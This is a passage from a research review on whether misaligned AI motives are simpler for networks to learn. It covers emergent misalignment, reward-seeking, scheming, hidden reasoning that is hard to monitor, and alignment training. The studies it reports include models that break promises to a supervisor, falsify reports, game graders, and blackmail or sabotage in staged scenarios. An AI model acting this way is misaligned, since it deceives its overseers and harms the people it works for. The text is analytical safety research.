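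A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine only, or to give harmful answers in general. Both rules fit the training examples. The general rule is shorter in English because the narrow one needs a condition about medicine. Soligo and colleagues compared the two in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026) and, as Li and colleagues report, argued that general misalignment is easier to induce.

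Calling a solution "easier" is a claim about simplicity only if the measure of simplicity is stated. One possible measure is efficiency, or how low the training loss gets for a given size of change to the parameters, which resembles the weight norm. Another is stability, or how little the loss rises when the parameters are disturbed, which resembles the volume around a solution. Both measures apply to changes to an existing network, so a general solution that did well on them would be simple for that network, regardless of how long its description is in English or Python.

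Some evidence suggests that the general solution is small. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, a benchmark from November 2026, notes that the effect appears even when fine-tuning adds only a single rank-one matrix to the model, which takes few numbers to write down. The model presumably already has a representation of harmful advice, so fine-tuning may only have to activate it. But a narrow solution might also fit into an addition of that size, so this result doesn't establish which solution is smaller.

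In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) searched for better-behaved alternatives by trying 29 schedules for the learning rate (the size of each training step) on one model and one narrow data set. No schedule produced both broadly better behaviour and a similar or lower training loss. This would be expected if the narrow solution were hard to reach, but that solution might also exist even though these schedules did not reach it. The search did not measure how simple the alternatives were.

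### How far the harm spreads

Li and colleagues found that the harm doesn't spread evenly across prompts. They fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, in 12 combinations of model and data set, and tested them on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activations on each prompt and measured how far these were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts that were further away drew less harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

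Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each network, so predictions for individual prompts are probably less accurate. The pattern still counts against the view that the model becomes evil everywhere, because distance from the training data should matter little if the learned rule were "be harmful". The rule may depend on context and be neither fully narrow nor fully general, in which case comparing a narrow rule with a general one would leave out what the network learned.

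The format of the training data also affects how often a model gives misaligned answers. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, with the patient's situation as the input to a function, and rewrote insecure code as requests for advice. The rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 per cent, although the content was the same. Measuring simplicity by the length of the rule in English would not predict this, since "give harmful answers" is equally short in both formats. A measure relative to the network might, but somebody would have to calculate it before the fine-tuning.

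An earlier explanation was that models trained on different harmful data develop much the same internal direction for misalignment. Li and colleagues confirmed this for data in similar formats. In one model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it misbehave more. So there may be several general solutions, and it is premature to call any one of them "the" simple solution.

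Other recent work raises doubts about how stable the effect is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a few good examples could undo the misalignment almost immediately. Much of this rapid reversal depended on the lengths of the responses in the two data sets. When the lengths were matched, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. A study that compared the stability of two solutions without matching such details could therefore mistake an effect of the data for an effect of simplicity.

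The effect also occurs in reward models, which score answers to supply the reward for training other models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained one on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single domain, with the harmful answer marked as better. That model's preferences reversed in seven other domains. Fine-tuning on any narrow set of preferences brought the model's representations of sound and harmful answers closer together, but only harmful data then moved the harmful ones to the side the model favours. The "compression" in the title refers to this loss of separation, not to a shorter description, so the study doesn't test whether the general preference is simpler.

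*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet agree on why narrow data has such broad effects. It also cites work in which measured misalignment changed substantially when a different judge scored the same answers. Even a settled explanation would tell us only indirectly about schemers. The models in these experiments are trained on harmful examples and misbehave openly, whereas a schemer would come out of training that rewards good behaviour and would hide its misalignment.

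### Motives that cause their own selection

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes how to predict which motives will last under reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever produced highly rewarded actions. A motive here is anything in the model that promotes actions predicted to lead to some outcome. The method involves drawing a causal diagram, working out what each motive would make the model do, and estimating how much those actions would help the motive keep its influence. The prediction combines this "fitness" with implicit priors, which cover everything else that makes some motives more likely than others.

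In the simplest version, where only reward determines which motives survive training, three kinds of motive can be maximally fit. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. Schemers want something else that their influence after training would help bring about. A mixture of narrow drives, each useful in some situations, can also earn full reward if the drives have the right strengths. All three meet the requirement of equal reward by construction, so which one training selects depends on the priors.

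| Motive | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | One motive covers every situation; no reasoning about distant goals | Developers can expose reward-seekers by offering reward for openly bad behaviour |
| Scheming | One motive covers every situation; a great many goals would do | Extra reasoning; may mistake a test for a real opportunity |
| Mixture of narrow drives | Fast to run | Does worse in unfamiliar situations |
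| What the developers intended | Prominent in the training text | Loses reward wherever the reward is flawed |

Simplicity is one of several priors. It favours both schemers and fitness-seekers over models with a mixture of motives, because one general motive may need fewer parameters than many special ones. It doesn't obviously favour schemers over fitness-seekers, though the counting argument does. A preference for speed favours fitness-seekers. A schemer that always pursues reward in training doesn't use its machinery for deciding when to stop, and might lose it. That would make the model simpler, so in this case simplicity counts against the schemer.

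The post doesn't assign sizes to these priors, so it organises the evidence without predicting which motives training will select. It also notes that its definition of a motive is broad enough to describe any behaviour, by attributing to the model a motive to take exactly the actions it takes. Armstrong and Mindermann used this construction, the greedy planner, to show that behaviour doesn't determine reward. The post allows this breadth because it uses motives only to predict behaviour and makes no claim about mechanisms inside the network. But an argument about how many parameters a motive takes up requires a mechanism, because a motive that an observer merely attributes to the model has no parameters.

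Developers also test models before release and change the training if they dislike what they find. This selects against a model that chases reward openly, but it could select for a schemer good enough to pass the tests. The order of events may also matter, because a model punished early for one kind of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have worked. A commenter on the post added that it leaves out reflection, in which an AI examines and revises its own motives. The author later agreed that reflection might even be the dominant cause.

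### How a rare habit could take over

A toy model shows how a prior and an advantage in reward might combine. Suppose a language model reasons about how its answer will be graded in a fraction p of its attempts. These attempts earn an average reward of r, and the others earn s, so the expected reward is

p × r + (1 − p) × s.

If training adjusts the log-odds of p in whatever direction raises this reward, the log-odds grow at a rate proportional to

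p × (1 − p) × (r − s).

When p is small, reasoning about the grader spreads slowly because training can reinforce only what the model tries. Meanwhile, the model gets better at the task by ordinary means, which raises s and closes the gap. Reasoning about the grader takes over only if it spreads before the gap closes.

Training on many kinds of task can favor the habit of reasoning about the grader over ordinary skills, provided that the habit carries over from one task to the next and the skills mostly don't. Every task then strengthens the habit, but only one strengthens each skill. In the simplest case, a habit that starts out half as common needs about twice as many kinds of task to prevail over the skills. If 50 kinds are enough for a habit that initially appears in one attempt in 1,000, a habit that appears in one in 10,000 needs about 500.

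The prior p therefore affects how many tasks a motive needs. If p halved with each extra bit in the motive's description, ten extra bits would multiply the number of tasks by about a thousand. But p is just how often the model tries something at the start of reinforcement learning, which depends heavily on the text it learned from. The toy model doesn't connect p to program length or to the number of parameters. It also assumes that every attempt either reasons about the grader or doesn't, and that the two kinds of skill develop separately.

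### Separating reward-seeking from good intentions

A model motivated to please its grader and a model motivated to do what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To distinguish the two motives, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

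The researchers fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides. In one version, the documents implied that the grader preferred one style of Python code and that users preferred another. A second copy of the model was trained on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote code in the grader's preferred style, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'. The preferences had to conflict because a model that learned only the grader's preference might reasonably infer that users shared it. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been simpler, because models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test.

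To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, another to please the user and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the copy trained to please the user leaning slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way.

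They then examined copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved during a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents implied | Early copy | Late copy |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and leadership wants honesty | 40 per cent | 87 per cent |
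| The grader rewards honesty, and leadership wants the task finished | 24 per cent | 9 per cent |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early copy and about 68 in the late one. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late copies also followed the grader's coding preferences more than the early ones did on average, though the trend was weak or uncertain on some sets. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the effect changed little during training, which makes it less likely that the late copies were simply better at absorbing documents.

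This is good and unusually direct evidence of what training produced, since it comes from testing a motive by changing a belief. It is much weaker evidence of why training produced it. The two motives probably didn't receive equal reward in the o3 run, because a grader with any flaws gives more reward to a model that looks for them. Models trained to exploit flawed graders did become more sensitive to the grader's preferences. The average shift in code style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in another open model, Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow because tracking the grader works in many environments. They base this on the motive's usefulness and don't compare the simplicity of the two motives.

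The method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to something else. Both care what the grader thinks, so both would switch from one style of code to the other. An experimenter could tell them apart only by changing the model's beliefs about what reward leads to, for example by implying that a high score would no longer protect its goals.

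### What models write while they reason

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, so a schemer might reveal its plans there. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* argues that the lack of such evidence is informative. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, knows a lot about how AI is trained, can reason for many steps, and sometimes exploits flaws in its reward. Yet its written reasoning in ordinary training tasks shows no scheming, even in a version whose developers put no pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. For the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, the post puts the probability of scheming at about 15 per cent, down from about 25.

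The explanation starts with the human text the model learned from. People who work hard at a mathematics problem rarely do so as part of a plot, so a model that imitates them is unlikely to reason like a plotter. The same parameters also produce both short answers and long chains of reasoning, which makes it harder for the model to be pleasant in one and scheming in the other. The author gives little weight to the extra reasoning that scheming would require. If training began with a model that already schemed, the author would expect the scheming to persist even under a mild length penalty.

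The post also considers how much a model learns from reinforcement learning. A few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, and most of that information concerns ways of solving problems. Getting the model to "try hard and exploit existing knowledge" might take only a few kilobytes. But even one kilobyte is 8,000 bits, and Carlsmith's limit for pointing at a goal the model already understands was 50 bits, so a shortage of information can't rule out scheming. The post relies instead on the point that a model seldom knows how its work will be graded, which makes learning to try in the right way more efficient than learning to work out what the grader wants.

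That last point looks weaker now. A commenter objected that a late copy from the o3 run tries to guess what the reward looks like "explicitly, at length, across environments". The author replied that those examples came from tests designed to provoke this behaviour, and narrowed the claim to regular training environments. In their own targeted tests, Højmark and colleagues found reasoning about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts from two o3 copies. They also cite a finding by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In about 5 per cent of episodes sampled from ordinary training, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned.

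Scheming requires a goal beyond the reward, so thinking about a grader isn't enough to count as scheming. The same commenter suggested that DeepSeek-R1 doesn't scheme because it has no hidden goals and doesn't plan far enough ahead. The evidence is therefore still consistent with the claim that ordinary training hasn't produced many schemers, but it undermines the idea that models don't know enough to tailor their behavior to the grader.

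A lack of scheming in a model's written reasoning is also becoming weaker evidence that the model is not scheming. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. A schemer that can do more of its thinking internally has less need to write down its plans. None of this evidence measures simplicity, because the human text that a model learned from could make scheming rare even if a schemer's goal were the shortest available.

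### A simpler solution with a higher loss

In most of these cases, the training data are consistent with several motives. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that training can select a simple but wrong solution even when the data single out the right one. Suppose a long specification describes exactly how an AI should behave, including exceptions and moral distinctions. A cruder rule that fits most of the examples would have a slightly higher loss, but might use far fewer effective parameters.

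They measure simplicity with the local learning coefficient λ, which is lower for simpler solutions. Let u be the simple wrong solution and v the complicated right one. Leaving out smaller terms, Bayesian learning from n examples gives

log odds of u over v ≈ (λ(v) − λ(u)) × log n − (loss(u) − loss(v)) × n.

As in the tiny network that compresses six inputs, the simpler solution is favored only until there is enough data. If the right solution's learning coefficient is 1,000 higher and its loss is 0.001 lower per example, the simpler, wrong solution is favored until there are about 17 million examples.

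This trade-off supports the deception argument most strongly when the two losses are equal, as they would be for a schemer that behaves perfectly in training. The second term then disappears, and the odds in favour of the simpler solution are roughly n raised to the power of the difference in λ. With a million examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 1,000 to 1, and more data of the same kind increases them. But if the honest model has the lower λ, the odds favour it just as strongly, and nobody has measured λ for either model.

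So the proposal fixes its measure of simplicity in advance and makes a definite prediction for equal losses, but it does not document any motive that training selected. The theorem also describes Bayesian learning, not SGD. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite experiments with small transformers on linear regression as evidence that SGD behaves similarly. Training first approached a solution that generalised and had a lower estimated coefficient, then moved to one that memorised its examples. The simpler solution was the better one in that case, but they claim that a misaligned solution would often be simpler. This claim rests on the assumption that human values are complex, and Hubinger's argument about internally aligned models depends on the same assumption.

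### How far alignment training carries over

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, examined which kinds of training give a model good motives that last in new situations. It used staged scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22 per cent of the time.

They first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which an AI resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then generated new sets of transcripts with added instructions that encouraged the AI to reason about its values, and removed the instructions before training. The AI resisted in these transcripts too, but it was more likely to explain why. Training on the best of these sets lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

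Both sets of transcripts show the same choice, so both fit a narrow rule against taking this sort of bait as well as a general concern for ethics. Description length may explain why better reasons helped. A narrow rule can predict that the AI will refuse but not the reasons it gives. Including those reasons increases the narrow rule's errors, so the general rule gives a shorter total description after fewer examples. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the reasons may have helped in some other way.

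In the researchers' most efficient data set, the AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas but faces no temptations itself. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the staged scenarios, with a misalignment rate of about 1 per cent, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

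Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs also reduced misbehaviour, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4 models misbehaved because their safety training consisted mostly of conversations. They suggest that when the models were given tools and a dramatic situation, they acted on what they had learned about AIs from ordinary text, including science fiction. On this account, safety training starts with a model that has already learned a set of characters, some much more familiar than others. A familiar character may be easy to learn without being simple by any measure chosen in advance.

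Kutasov and colleagues don't measure simplicity, though the 28-fold reduction in data resembles a prequential measure, which counts a rule as simple if a network learns it from few examples. But they compared different data sets and couldn't tell whether the model learned the same motive from each. Their tests also record only behaviour, so a model could score well by learning to recognise staged scenarios.

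Lindsey is less optimistic about such training. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Like *Teaching Claude Why*, his update offers no measure of simplicity. It sets out a research programme in which he wants to use a model's internal activations to investigate what it was thinking when it misbehaved. This could eventually help identify the motive that training produced.

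Experiments on emergent misalignment and on training in good character can't be compared fairly, because they start from different models, use different data and count different things as success. So although the effects of narrow bad data can spread widely and those of training in good character often don't, this doesn't show that bad motives are simpler than good ones. A better test would fine-tune the same model on matched good and bad examples, and estimate beforehand how large a parameter change the narrow and general solutions need in each case. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* takes a step towards this by pairing each harmful data set with a matched harmless one, and by checking whether a model has become misaligned or merely less capable.
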